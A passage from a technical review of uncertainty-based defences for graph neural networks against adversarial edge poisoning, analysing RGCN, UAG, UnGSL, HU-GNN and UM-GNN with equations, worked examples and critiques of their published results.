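| Node copying, as a defence for A | A borrows other papers' neighbours, so the edge drops out | The edge drops out, but B and papers like it may be among those whose neighbours A borrows |
| Signed edges | The edge is likely to be absent or negative, or to have a small coefficient | The edge is likely to be positive with a large coefficient, so B's message counts almost in full |

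The smooth-graph model and the Bayesian version of node copying change the edge only during training. Both predict on the observed graph, where A and B are still neighbours. The copying defence and SpaM also change what reaches A at prediction time. Only SpaM can make the false edge help the defender, because if it correctly marks the edge as negative, B's message pushes A away from B's class.

An edge between similar papers is harder to detect, but it also does less harm. In the example with a feature of +1 or −1, A and its three genuine neighbours have an average feature of 1. Adding a typical paper from the other class, with a feature of −1, lowers the average to 0.6, while adding an unusual one that resembles A, with a feature of 0.5, lowers it only to 0.9. To do the same damage with similar papers, an attacker would have to add more edges or choose papers whose own neighbours are typical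 of the wrong class. The second option works because a two-layer GCN also passes those neighbours' features to A.

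## RGCN, UAG and UnGSL: reducing the weight of uncertain nodes

The methods described so far replace, resample or re-sign edges. RGCN, UAG and UnGSL instead keep the edges and give less weight to nodes whose estimated uncertainty is high. Their computation grows with the number of edges rather than the number of node pairs.

### RGCN: a mean and a variance for every node

An ordinary GCN layer represents each node by a list of numbers. *Robust Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) replaces each number with a Gaussian distribution, so each node $j$ in its robust GCN (RGCN) has a vector of means $\mu_j$ and a vector of variances $\sigma_j$. Zhu and colleagues expected false edges to introduce information that fits badly with the rest, and this misfit to increase the variance.

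The first layer computes both vectors from the node's own features:

$$\mu_i^{(1)} = \rho\big(x_i W_\mu^{(0)}\big), \qquad \sigma_i^{(1)} = \rho\big(x_i W_\sigma^{(0)}\big).$$

Here $\rho$ is an activation function, which for the variances is ReLU, so they can't be negative. Each later layer computes an attention weight $\alpha_j = \exp(-\gamma\sigma_j)$ for every node and then combines each node with its neighbours:

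$$\mu_i' = \rho\Big(\sum_{j}\frac{\mu_j\odot\alpha_j}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i\tilde d_j}}\,W_\mu\Big), \qquad \sigma_i' = \rho\Big(\sum_{j}\frac{\sigma_j\odot\alpha_j\odot\alpha_j}{\tilde d_i\tilde d_j}\,W_\sigma\Big).$$

The sums include node $i$ itself, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The weights appear squared in the variance because multiplying a random quantity by $c$ multiplies its variance by $c^2$. Zhu and colleagues set $\gamma = 1$, so a message with variance 0.1 keeps 90% of its strength and one with variance 1 keeps 37%. After the last layer, RGCN draws a sample from each node's Gaussian and turns it into class probabilities. The training loss includes a small KL penalty that pulls the first-layer Gaussians towards a prior with mean 0 and variance 1.

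On clean graphs, RGCN's accuracy was 82.8% on Cora, 71.2% on Citeseer and 79.1% on Pubmed, within two points of the GCN and GAT on each dataset. Zhu and colleagues then tested the three networks against randomly added edges, Nettack, and RL-S2V, an evasion attack that uses reinforcement learning. RGCN was the most accurate throughout, but all three lost accuracy quickly when Nettack changed the target's edges directly.

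The Nettack budget was also fairly small. The targets were test nodes with more than 10 edges, and the plots for direct attacks stop at five changes, so the attacker never changed as much as half of a target's neighbourhood. The usual budget of degree plus two would allow at least 13 changes.

### What RGCN's variance responds to

The equations give little support to the idea that variance absorbs the effect of false edges. A node's first-layer variance depends only on its own features and the trained weights, so an attacker can't alter it directly by changing the node's edges. In later layers, the variance depends on the neighbours' variances but not on whether their means agree.

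For example, suppose a paper and its three neighbours each have variance 0.2. Ignoring the attention and the learned weights, their plain average has variance 0.2/4 = 0.05. If an attacker adds two papers from another class with the same variance, the average over six has variance 0.2/6, or about 0.033. The computed variance falls even though the neighbourhood now contains papers from conflicting classes.

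Zhu and colleagues report that the average first-layer variance of attacked nodes rises with the number of Nettack changes. If their code follows the published equation, the rise must come from retraining, which changes $W_\sigma$ for every node. They plot only the attacked nodes, so other nodes' variances may have risen too. The effect on the messages is small in any case, since the plotted averages lie between 0.14 and 0.26, which lowers the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.77.

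The attention seems to help somewhat. On Cora with randomly added edges, RGCN was more accurate with it than without it ($\gamma = 0$), and the gap widened as the noise increased. Larger values of $\gamma$ lowered accuracy, probably because they also block messages along real edges.

Shanthamallu, Thiagarajan and Spanias (2020), in *Uncertainty-Matching Graph Neural Networks to Defend Against Poisoning Attacks*, object that RGCN's uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it describes noise in the nodes' representations but not uncertainty about the trained weights. They also point out that the variances are uncalibrated, so a given variance doesn't correspond to a known error rate, and that the method's success depends on the choice of prior.

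For given means, sampling noise in the last layer can only raise the expected cross-entropy. Without the KL penalty, training would therefore tend to shrink the variances towards zero, where every node has weight 1. With a very strong penalty, every first-layer variance would be close to 1 and every node's weight would be near 0.37. The attention would treat all nodes alike in both cases, so its ability to distinguish them depends on the penalty's strength. Zhu and colleagues show how accuracy varies with that strength only for the clean Cora graph.

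### Edge dropout as approximate Bayesian inference

Monte Carlo dropout can supply the epistemic uncertainty that RGCN lacks. On a graph, dropout can remove edges as well as parts of the neural network, and *Bayesian Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Connection Sampling* (Hasanzadeh, Hajiramezanali et al., 2020) shows why this is also approximate Bayesian inference.

Let $z_{vu}$ be 0 if the program drops the edge from $u$ to $v$ and 1 if it keeps it. Leaving out the degree weights, a GCN layer with edge dropout is

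$$h_v' = \rho\Big(\sum_{u} z_{vu}\,h_u W\Big) = \rho\Big(\sum_{u} h_u W_{vu}\Big), \qquad W_{vu} = z_{vu}W.$$

The step from the middle to the right moves the randomness from the graph to the weights. Dropping an edge has the same effect as keeping it and giving it a weight matrix of zeros. The network now has a separate random weight matrix for every edge, which equals zero with probability $\pi$ and a shared matrix $M$ otherwise. This is a simple family of distributions of the kind that variational inference needs. With a Gaussian-like prior on each matrix, the KL divergence for one edge is approximately, up to constants,

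$$\frac{1-\pi}{2}\,\|M\|^2 - H(\pi),$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the coin flip that drops the edge. If the drop rate is fixed, $H(\pi)$ is a constant, and what remains is weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. Ordinary training with edge dropout and weight decay therefore maximises an approximate ELBO, and repeated runs with different dropped edges give samples from an approximate posterior.

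Hasanzadeh and colleagues learn the drop rate. The entropy term alone would pull the rate towards 0.5, so they add a prior on it. Their method can also drop a connection for some feature channels and keep it for others. With four layers on Cora, their network reached 82.2% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for ordinary dropout and 73.4% for edge dropout at a fixed rate. Their experiments cover accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates, but not attacks.

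In the Bayesian reading, the posterior is over the weights attached to each edge, not over whether the edge is genuine. All edges in a layer share one drop rate, so the rate can't single out a false edge. VGCN, by contrast, learns a probability for each pair of nodes. The repeated runs measure how much a node's prediction changes when random edges are dropped.

### UAG: two uncertainty scores

*Uncertainty-aware Attention Graph Neural Network for Defending Adversarial Attacks* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents a defence based on this kind of dropout. The system, UAG, has one network for model (epistemic) uncertainty, one for data (aleatoric) uncertainty, and a third that classifies nodes using both scores.

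The model-uncertainty network is a two-layer GCN that applies dropout to layers, channels, nodes and edges. Its weight matrix for the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$W_{uv} = B_{uv}\odot B_u\odot W,$$

where the random number $B_{uv}$ switches the whole edge on or off and the random vector $B_u$ does the same for individual channels of node $u$. If every entry of $B_u$ is zero, the node drops out entirely. UAG runs this network $T$ times and measures the variance of each class probability across the runs, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \hat Y_t^2 - \big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \hat Y_t\big)^2$. It then reduces the variances for the different classes to one number per node. Like mutual information, this score is zero for an ambiguous node if all the runs agree.

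The data-uncertainty score is meant to cover such ambiguous cases. It is based on label diversity, the number of distinct labels within a few steps of a node. Attacks tend to increase it by connecting nodes of different classes, and Feng and colleagues found that accuracy usually drops sharply as diversity increases. Most labels are unknown, so a second GCN learns to predict the diversity. For each node, it outputs a Gaussian whose mean is the predicted label and whose variance is the predicted diversity.

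UAG converts each score $U_u$ into a weight:

$$\mathrm{Att}(u) = \exp(-\zeta U_u), \qquad \zeta = \alpha\exp\big(-\beta\,\mathrm{Range}(U)\big).$$

The range is the difference between the first and third quartiles of the scores over all nodes. With the paper's settings, $\alpha = 15$ and $\beta = 2.5$, a range of 0.2 gives $\zeta = 15e^{-0.5} \approx 9.1$. A node with uncertainty 0.05 then has weight 0.63, and a node with uncertainty 0.3 has weight 0.07. Each node keeps the smaller of its model-based and data-based weights, and an edge takes the smaller weight of the two nodes it joins:

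$$\mathrm{Att}(u,v) = \min\big(\mathrm{Att}(u), \mathrm{Att}(v)\big).$$

An edge between these two nodes therefore has weight 0.07 in both directions.

The range is included because an attack can raise the uncertainty of all nodes together, but it only partly corrects for this. If every score doubles, the range becomes 0.4 and $\zeta$ falls to 5.5, but the two weights still fall, to 0.58 and 0.04.

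The formula protects a node well when the intruders are more uncertain than the other nodes. In the earlier example of a paper with three genuine neighbours and two intruders, the average feature is 0.33 without a defence. If the intruders have uncertainty 0.3 and every other node has 0.05, the weighted average is about 0.9.

### UAG under attack

Feng and colleagues tested UAG on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed with 10% of the nodes labelled for training, against random added edges, DICE and Metattack. Their plots show that UAG was more accurate than the GCN, GAT and RGCN under all three attacks, and that using both scores usually worked better than using either alone. DICE was especially damaging to GAT and RGCN. The methods ranked similarly under Metattack, which is more encouraging because Metattack optimises its changes. However, none of the three attacks was designed to counter UAG's defence.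 Mujkanovic and colleagues later designed adaptive attacks for RGCN but not for UAG.

A bigger problem is that the training targets come from the clean graph, whereas a defender facing a poisoning attack has only the poisoned one. Feng and colleagues train the second GCN to predict diversity, which they measure by counting the distinct labels among each node's labelled neighbours within two steps. They don't say whether they retrained the networks after each attack, but even if they did, the targets contain information that the attacker is supposed to have corrupted.

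Counting labels on the poisoned graph would be the obvious substitute, and the count might be informative because false edges tend to raise it. However, it would rise most under attacks that are usually less harmful. Suppose a paper's labelled neighbours all belong to its own class. Five false edges to papers in five other classes can raise the count from 1 to 6. If the five edges instead lead to papers in the same wrong class, and those papers' own neighbours share that class, the count can rise only to 2. This second attack usually does more harm because all five edges push the prediction towards one class.

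The data-uncertainty network has a second loss, which covers unlabelled nodes and pushes a node's predicted Gaussian to be more similar to those of close nodes than to those of more distant ones. On a poisoned graph, an intruder is one step from its target, so this loss pushes their Gaussians to be similar.

Another experiment suggests that part of the benefit may not require uncertainty scores. Feng and colleagues gave all edges the same fixed weight and found that lower weights preserved accuracy better under random attack. They also found that UAG's weights moved towards zero as the attack grew. VGCN's low edge priors raised the same possibility. Feng and colleagues argue that UAG has the advantage of adapting the weights to each node, but a GCN with the best fixed weight for each attack size would be a stronger baseline than an unmodified GCN.

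### UnGSL: a confidence threshold for every node

Graph structure learning methods train a refined graph together with a GNN. Many compute an edge weight $S_{ij}$ from the similarity between two nodes' embeddings. Han, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Graph Structure Learning* that similarity is not enough, because a node can be similar to its neighbours and still carry ambiguous information. Their module, UnGSL, modifies the edge weights that an existing method learns.

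Han and colleagues first train the existing method as usual and record the entropy $u_j$ of its prediction for each node. They turn this into a confidence $e^{-u_j}$ between 0 and 1, and then train the method again with modified weights:

$$\hat S_{ij} = S_{ij}\,\psi\big(e^{-u_j}-\varepsilon_i\big), \qquad \psi(x) = \begin{cases}\tau\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(x) & x\ge 0\\ \beta & x<0.\end{cases}$$

Each node that receives messages has its own learned threshold $\varepsilon_i$. Han and colleagues fix $\tau$ at 2 and tune $\beta$ between 0.001 and 1. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.4, the value they use for one of the methods on Cora. A neighbour with entropy 0.1 has confidence 0.90, so its edge weight rises to 1.2 times its original value. A neighbour with entropy 1.2 has confidence 0.30, so its edge weight falls to 0.4 times its original value.

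UnGSL's weights depend on the direction of the message. If a low-uncertainty node and a high-uncertainty node share an edge, the uncertain node can still receive a strong message while sending a weak one. UAG's minimum rule would weaken both messages. Making the graph symmetric again lowered UnGSL's score by 0.8 points on Cora but only 0.1 on Citeseer.

Han and colleagues motivate the rule with an inequality. In a simplified linear network, a node's class probabilities after averaging are a weighted mean of its neighbours' probabilities. The entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted mean of the entropies of its parts, so the neighbours' uncertainty sets a lower bound on the node's own. The inequality is correct, but it concerns confidence rather than accuracy. If all of a node's neighbours are intruders confidently assigned to the same class, and that class is wrong for the node, the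 bound is low and the node will be confidently misclassified.

Han and colleagues added UnGSL to six methods and tested them on up to seven graphs. These are the accuracies in per cent on three of the graphs:

| Base method | Cora | With UnGSL | Citeseer | With UnGSL | Flickr | With UnGSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRCN | 84.7 | 85.8 | 72.5 | 73.9 | 59.6 | 63.9 |
| Pro-GNN | 80.4 | 81.9 | 67.9 | 69.7 | 61.7 | 61.9 |
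| PROSE | 81.1 | 81.9 | 72.3 | 73.1 | 59.8 | 64.7 |
| IDGL | 84.5 | 84.9 | 72.5 | 73.7 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| SLAPS | 72.9 | 74.3 | 70.1 | 72.1 | 83.9 | 84.9 |
| SUBLIME | 83.3 | 84.2 | 72.4 | 74.3 | 88.7 | 89.2 |

Accuracy rose in all 37 combinations of method and graph that fitted into memory. Han and colleagues report an average relative gain of 2.07%, but a few large gains raise the average, including 8.3 points for GRCN on Roman-empire, a graph with very little homophily. The median gain is 0.8 points. On a graph with 169,343 nodes, convergence took about 9% longer, but that figure can't include the initial training run, so the whole procedure takes roughly twice as long as the base method.

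Uncertain neighbours seem to be useful, because UnGSL did worse with $\beta = 0$, which cuts them off completely, than with a positive $\beta$. Learning the thresholds also helped, although some probably change very little during training. A node's threshold affects only the messages it receives, so if the node is far from any labelled node, the classification loss barely changes the threshold. It then stays near its random starting value unless the base method's own penalties move it.

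Han and colleagues tested robustness with random noise on Cora, but didn't test an optimised attack. With 80% extra edges, GRCN's accuracy fell from 84.7% to 69.4%, and GRCN with UnGSL fell from 85.8% to 70.6%. They report that the relative improvement grew from 1.34% to 1.69%, but the gain in points hardly changed (1.1 against 1.2), so UnGSL made GRCN more accurate without making it noticeably more robust to added edges. There is better evidence that UnGSL made IDGL more robust, since its gain grew from 0.4 points to 2.2. With 80% of the labels wrong, UnGSL's gain was 4.0 points for GRCN and 0.9 for IDGL.

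### Scores for communities and the whole graph

*Hierarchical Uncertainty-Aware Graph Neural Network* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2025) criticises UAG and UnGSL as "flat" because they give each node one score at one scale. Neither method can therefore rely on a wider community when a node's immediate neighbours are misleading. The paper also criticises them for not updating the uncertainty from layer to layer.

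Their network, HU-GNN, computes uncertainty for nodes, for learned communities and for the whole graph. A node's uncertainty $u_i$ is a learned function of its average squared distance from its neighbours, so unlike RGCN's variance it does respond to disagreement. Each neighbour's attention weight contains the factor $\exp(-u_j)$. HU-GNN then assigns every node to a community, measures how much the community's members differ, and forms the final representation

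$$h_i^{\text{final}} = \lambda_i h_i + \lambda_C h_C + \lambda_G h_G,$$

where $h_C$ and $h_G$ represent the community and the whole graph. The weights $\lambda$ sum to 1 and shrink as the corresponding uncertainty grows. A paper whose neighbours contradict it can therefore rely more on its community. The shift has a limit, because $u$ lies between 0 and 1. The uncertainty factor ranges from 1 down to 0.37, so on its own it can't reduce one source relative to another by more than a factor of 2.7. Anything beyond that must come from the learned attention.

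On clean data, HU-GNN was the most accurate model on five of six graphs, with 84.9% on Cora against 83.6% for UnGSL. Removing the community level lowered its accuracy on Cora by 2.5 points, and removing the global level lowered it by 1.8. Choi and colleagues also tested robustness on Cora. The comparison includes GNNGuard, which filters edges by similarity, and RUNG, which uses a robust form of averaging. The last three columns show how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost.

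| Model | Clean accuracy | Loss with 20% of edges rewired | Loss under Metattack, 5% of edges | Loss with feature noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HU-GNN | 84.9% | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| UnGSL | 83.6% | 4.1 | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| RUNG | 84.1% | 5.8 | 8.6 | 7.1 |
| GNNGuard | 83.9% | 6.1 | 9.6 | 7.7 |
| GCN | 81.5% | 12.0 | 26.2 | 9.2 |

HU-GNN and UnGSL were both robust to Metattack, and HU-GNN's hierarchy seems to help a little. The undefended GCN lost 26 points, far more than the 8 that Zügner and Günnemann measured with the same budget on Cora-ML, though the graph and the number of labels differ. The table lists UnGSL as a single method, and Choi and colleagues don't name the base method they attached it to. They describe HU-GNN as resilient to adaptive attacks but don't describe any attack designed around its uncertainty scores.

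The theory behind HU-GNN is less reassuring than the experiments. One theorem suggests that its error on graphs with little homophily is of order $(1-q)^k$, where $q$ is the chance that a node two steps away shares the target's class and $k$ is the number of such nodes. This is the probability that all $k$ nodes mislead. With $q = 0.6$ and $k = 5$, that probability is about 1%, but a majority of the five would mislead about 32% of the time. The bound therefore requires a single correct node to outweigh all the others. It also assumes that the nodes mislead independently, and an attacker can easily break that independence.

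### Uncertain honest nodes and confident intruders

All these systems treat uncertainty as a sign that a node's message is unreliable, but nodes that no attacker has touched can be uncertain too. About a fifth of the real edges in Cora join papers of different classes. A paper on machine learning for genetics may have mixed vocabulary and mixed citations, and all these scores except possibly RGCN's are likely to mark it as uncertain. Feng and colleagues' plot shows this, since accuracy falls with label diversity on the clean graph as well as on the attacked ones. Reducing the weight of such a paper discards information, and it may weaken the messages that other papers near the class boundary receive from some of their best neighbours.

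The intruders, meanwhile, are often ordinary papers in the middle of another class. In a targeted attack, the target gains several false edges while each intruder gains only one. The node with the contradictory neighbourhood is the target. Suppose that it is uncertain and that all five of its neighbours, three genuine and two false, are confident. Using the weights worked out above, the average feature in the running example becomes:

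| Rule | Weight of the paper's own features | Weight of each neighbour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| RGCN | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| UAG, formula as published | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| UAG, own features at full weight | 1 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| UnGSL | 1 | 1.2 | 0.31 |

RGCN and UnGSL make the target's position slightly worse, because its own features lose influence relative to the intruders' features. UAG's published formula also applies the minimum rule to a node's own features, so every term shrinks by the same factor and their proportions stay the same. If the code instead leaves a node's own features at full weight, the result is much better, because an uncertain paper then relies mainly on its own text. The experiment with fixed edge weights suggests that the code does this, since scaling every term equally should hardly affect accuracy.

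These rules do limit how far the damage spreads, because the target sends weaker messages to the papers around it. This matters more in a global attack that hits many nodes. The rules also work better if the attacker picks uncertain intruders, but an attacker who knows the rule would choose confident ones. If one of the three genuine neighbours is a boundary paper, UnGSL can reduce its weight to 0.4 and raise the intruders' weights to 1.2, which lowers the average to 0.23.

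A target's uncertainty may also fall again if the attacker adds enough false edges. Suppose the network predicts the class from the sign of the average feature, and dropout removes each edge with probability one half. With five false edges, the usual budget for this paper, 36% of the runs are right, 36% are wrong and the rest are tied, so the node is very uncertain. With ten false edges, 87% of the runs are wrong and 5% are right. The uncertainty is highest when the attack has only just succeeded.

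Global poisoning causes the same problem through the model's weights, because UAG runs dropout on a single network and UnGSL computes its entropies from a single trained model. Shanthamallu and colleagues also warn that a GNN's confidence may be poorly calibrated when the graph is poisoned.

An uncertainty score based only on node features would avoid this dependence when the attacker can change only edges. HU-GNN initially computes such a score by training a classifier on node features, without the graph, and subtracting each node's highest class probability from 1. In the published algorithm, however, the first layer replaces this score, before it is used, with one based on the node's neighbours, so the attacker's edges affect every uncertainty that enters the attention weights.

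## UM-GNN: learning from a poisoned network where it is confident

RGCN, UAG and UnGSL reduce the weight of doubtful nodes but still use the poisoned edges at prediction time. UM-GNN (short for "uncertainty matching"), by Shanthamallu and colleagues, predicts without them. It trains an ordinary GNN on the poisoned graph together with a second network that takes only node features as input and learns to match the GNN's predictions. A node is meant to count for more in this matching when the GNN's prediction for it is more certain. After training, only the second network makes predictions.

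Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Here the teacher is a two-layer GCN, though any GNN would work, and the student is a fully connected network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units.

### How a student can correct its teacher

Suppose 100 papers share a feature that is typical of their class, and false edges cause the teacher to misclassify 20 of them. The student doesn't use the edges, so it can't distinguish between the 100 papers. Its best fit is to give each one roughly an 80% probability of the right class, which corrects the teacher's 20 errors. Shanthamallu and colleagues plot accuracy during training for two poisoned graphs, and the student's lead over the teacher grows with the amount of noise.

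This works only while the teacher's errors are a minority among similar papers. If an attack makes the teacher misclassify 60 of the 100, the student learns the wrong class for all of them, including the 40 that the teacher got right. Real papers differ in their words, so the student can partly memorise the teacher's errors. On Cora, the student's first layer alone has about 46,000 weights for 2,708 papers.

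Shanthamallu and colleagues call the system immune to evasion attacks by design. This is true for attacks that change edges, because the trained student does not take edges as input. But a poisoning attack can still affect the student through the teacher's predictions.

The immunity does not cover changes to features, and the student may be more vulnerable to these because it relies on features alone. *Diffusion-Assisted Distillation for Self-Supervised Graph Representation Learning with MLPs* (2025) calls sensitivity to feature noise a well-known weakness of features-only networks and reports that earlier distilled students are also vulnerable to small adversarial feature changes. Zügner and Günnemann showed in a small experiment that Metattack can change features and edges together.

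### The three losses

UM-GNN trains both networks at once by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{ce} + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_m + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}_s.$$

The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{ce}$, is the teacher's usual cross-entropy on the labelled nodes. The second is the matching loss

$$\mathcal{L}_m = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(m_i\,\|\,f_i\big),$$

where $m_i$ and $f_i$ are the teacher's and the student's class probabilities for node $i$, and the weights $\beta_i$ sum to 1. It covers every node, labelled or not. The third, $\mathcal{L}_s$, is a label-smoothing term that pulls the student's predictions towards equal probabilities for all classes.

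None of these terms compares the student's predictions with the true labels, so the student learns about the labels only through the teacher. This seems like a missed opportunity, because the attacker in these experiments changes only edges, so the labels are the only supervision that is certainly clean. A cross-entropy term for the student would be easy to add.

The smoothing term is meant to protect the student when the teacher's confidence is poorly calibrated, but it is very weak. If both terms are averages over nodes, the best compromise for a single node is 99.7% of the teacher's prediction plus 0.3% of the uniform distribution. A larger coefficient would make the student less confident about that node but not change which class it ranks first, so smoothing does little to correct a wrong prediction.

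Shanthamallu and colleagues write that they don't use the student to regularise the teacher, but their published objective minimises the total loss over both networks' parameters. Unless the code blocks the gradient, the matching loss also trains the teacher towards predictions that a features-only network can reproduce. That could make the teacher more robust, since predictions caused by false edges are hard to reproduce from text.

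### What the uncertainty score measures

To find the uncertainty $U_i$ of a node, UM-GNN runs the teacher several times with dropout, averages its raw output scores (the logits), converts the averages to probabilities, and takes their entropy. Shanthamallu and colleagues call the result epistemic uncertainty, but it also contains aleatoric uncertainty, because UM-GNN doesn't subtract the average entropy of the individual runs.

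Averaging the logits also gives a confident run more weight than a less confident one. Suppose one run gives the first of two classes a probability of 98% and another gives it 27%. The average of the probabilities is 63%, with an entropy of 0.66 nats. Averaging the logits instead gives 81%, with an entropy of 0.49 nats, so the score understates the disagreement between the runs.

Mixing the two kinds of uncertainty may matter less here than it would for a detector of false edges. The student should learn from the teacher's reliable predictions, and either kind of uncertainty can make a prediction unreliable. However, a prediction split evenly between two topics can be correct for a paper that belongs to both, and giving it a low weight then discards correct information.

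### The sign of the weights

The text of the paper gives confident nodes more weight, but the printed formula does the opposite. Equation 6 defines the weights as

$$\beta_i = \frac{\exp(-\alpha_i)}{\sum_j \exp(-\alpha_j)}, \qquad \alpha_i = \log\frac{1}{1+U_i}.$$

Since $\log\frac{1}{1+U_i} = -\log(1+U_i)$, the two minus signs cancel:

$$\exp(-\alpha_i) = \exp\big(\log(1+U_i)\big) = 1+U_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta_i = \frac{1+U_i}{\sum_j (1+U_j)}.$$

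The weight therefore rises with uncertainty. Deleting the minus sign in front of $\alpha$ would make the weight proportional to $1/(1+U_i)$, which matches the text's description.

The same formula appears in the September 2020 preprint and the 2021 AAAI version. It also appears in the first author's dissertation (Shanthamallu, 2021, *Representation Learning for Graph Structured Data using Deep Neural Networks*), again next to a sentence that describes the opposite. The mistake may exist only in the write-up. Neither version of the paper links to any code, so it is hard to tell which sign the experiments used.

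The formula can't separate nodes very strongly with either sign. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely, which for Cora's seven classes gives $\ln 7 \approx 1.95$. These are the unnormalised weights for four possible predictions:

| Teacher's prediction for a Cora paper | Entropy | Weight as printed, $1+U$ | Weight as described, $1/(1+U)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for one class | 0 | 1 | 1 |
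| 94% for one class, 1% for each of the others | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| 28% for one class, 12% for each of the others | 1.88 | 2.88 | 0.35 |
| Equal probabilities | 1.95 | 2.95 | 0.34 |

The most and least trusted papers differ by a factor of less than 3. The limit is 2.8 on Citeseer, which has six classes, and 2.1 on Pubmed, which has three. In the earlier example of UAG's formula, two nodes with moderately different scores differed by a factor of 9.

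Suppose the poisoned teacher is right about 70% of the papers, with an entropy of 0.5 on each, and wrong about the other 30%, with an entropy of 1.2. With equal weights, the wrong predictions make up 30% of the total training weight. The described formula lowers this share to 23%, and the printed formula raises it to 39%. If the teacher is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, the share stays at 30% under all three weightings.

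Much of the preference for confident nodes comes from the matching loss itself. At the start of training, the student gives each of the seven classes a probability of about 1/7. Each paper then pushes up the student's score for the teacher's top class in proportion to the gap between the teacher's probability and 1/7. This gap is 0.80 for the 94% prediction in the table and 0.14 for the 28% prediction, so without weights the confident paper has 5.8 times the effect. The described weights would increase the ratio to about 13, and the printed weights would reduce it to 2.7. So even if the experiments used the wrong sign, the student would still have learned more from confident nodes at first, though by a smaller margin than with equal weights.

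### Results under attack

Shanthamallu and colleagues compared UM-GNN with the GCN, GAT and RGCN on the usual three citation graphs, with the standard training labels. They averaged results over 20 poisoned graphs at each noise level for each of four global attacks. They didn't run Metattack, PGD or FGA on Pubmed because the available implementations needed too much computation.

| Attack | Changes, as a share of the original edges | UM-GNN's gain over the baselines, in points |
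|---|---|---|
| Random added edges | 10–100% | 5–10 |
| DICE | 10–100% | up to about 15 (Citeseer, at 100%) |
| Metattack | 1–10% | 3–5 |
| PGD | 1–10% | 1–2 |

UM-GNN's results also varied less from one poisoned graph to another. Under PGD, this consistency may matter more than the small gain in average accuracy.

The gains are largest under the attacks that don't optimise their changes, partly because those attacks make ten times as many changes, which leaves more room for improvement over a GCN. The way the student learns from the teacher may be another reason. Random edges make the teacher wrong about scattered papers, and the student can average those errors away. Metattack corrupts the teacher's weights, which can make the teacher wrong about many similar papers in the same way, and the student then learns those errors too.

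Shanthamallu and colleagues regard the PGD test as practically a white-box attack, because the GCN that generates the attack has the same architecture as the teacher. But the attack is computed without the student or the matching loss, so it is a transfer attack on the system as a whole. Mujkanovic and colleagues list UM-GNN in their survey of defences but did not design an adaptive attack for it.

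The paper presents the DICE result as evidence that UM-GNN can infer the graph's true community structure. A simpler explanation is that the attack makes the graph nearly useless, and the student predicts without it. About 80% of Cora's edges join papers of the same class. If the attacker makes as many changes as there are edges, half of them deletions, that share falls to about 30%. Adding the same number of random edges lowers it only to about 47%. A GCN on the DICE graph therefore mostly averages papers with others from the wrong classes, while the attack leaves the words in each paper unchanged.

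The most striking numbers come from FGA, the targeted attack. The targets were 100 test papers that a GCN had classified correctly on the clean graph: the 25 with the largest margins, the 25 with the smallest, and 50 random ones. Each target received as many edge changes as it had neighbours, in a separate attack. These are the shares of targets that each network misclassified:

| Graph | GCN | GAT | RGCN | UM-GNN |
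|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 78% | 71% | 73% | 21% |
| Citeseer | 73% | 74% | 76% | 23% |

With 100 targets, the standard error is about 4 points, so chance can't explain differences of 50 points or more. The GCN's poor result also supports the suspicion that FGA wasn't working properly in the node-copying experiments.

### A low features-only baseline

A network that ignores the graph keeps its accuracy however many edges an attacker changes, so it is the natural baseline for UM-GNN. The AAAI version reports that such a network reaches 55.1% accuracy on Cora, 46.5% on Citeseer and 71.4% on Pubmed, and dismisses these results as trivial. The preprint omits them. They are identical to those Kipf and Welling published in 2016, so Shanthamallu and colleagues probably took them from there instead of training a comparable network themselves.

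Later experiments found higher accuracy for a features-only network on Cora and especially on Citeseer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Graph-less Neural Networks*, report 59.2%, 59.6% and 67.6% for the three graphs. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) gives 64.6% for Cora and 67.7% for Citeseer in its Metattack experiments, which use a different selection of nodes. In those experiments, the features-only network came close to some dedicated defences. For example, a version of GraphSAGE that uses a low-rank approximation of the graph reached 68.9% on the poisoned Cora graph and 69.1% on Citeseer, which is 4.3 and 1.4 points more.

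A fair comparison would therefore show the features-only accuracy as a horizontal line on every plot. Once the GCN falls below that line, as Zügner and Günnemann found on Citeseer under Metattack, beating the GCN is little evidence that the uncertainty weights help.

Two more recent studies also attribute robustness to the features. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) tests GCNs with richer text features from language models. Under a strong Metattack, the best of these GCNs improved on the baseline's accuracy by 8% on Cora and 15% on Pubmed. *Less is More* (2025) pairs a GCN with a features-only network and trains them to produce similar representations of each node. This pair is less accurate than its competitors on the clean Cora graph but more accurate as Metattack's budget grows towards 25% of the edges. According to the paper, the features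 help keep the representations stable when the graph is corrupted. Neither result depends on an uncertainty score like UM-GNN's.

### What a student can do without the weights

UM-GNN does more than ignore the graph, because its student also learns from the teacher's predictions for thousands of unlabelled papers. *Graph-less Neural Networks* shows how much this contributes on clean graphs. Its system, GLNN, trains a features-only student on the true labels and on a GNN's predictions, with the same weight for every node's prediction:

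| Network | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features only, no teacher | 59.2% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| GLNN student, equal weights | 80.5% | 71.8% | 75.4% |
| GNN teacher | 80.5% | 70.3% | 75.4% |

Equal-weight distillation adds 21 points on Cora, 12 on Citeseer and 8 on Pubmed, enough for the student to match or beat its teacher. The accuracy of UM-GNN's student could therefore come mostly from distillation, and its robustness from predicting without edges.

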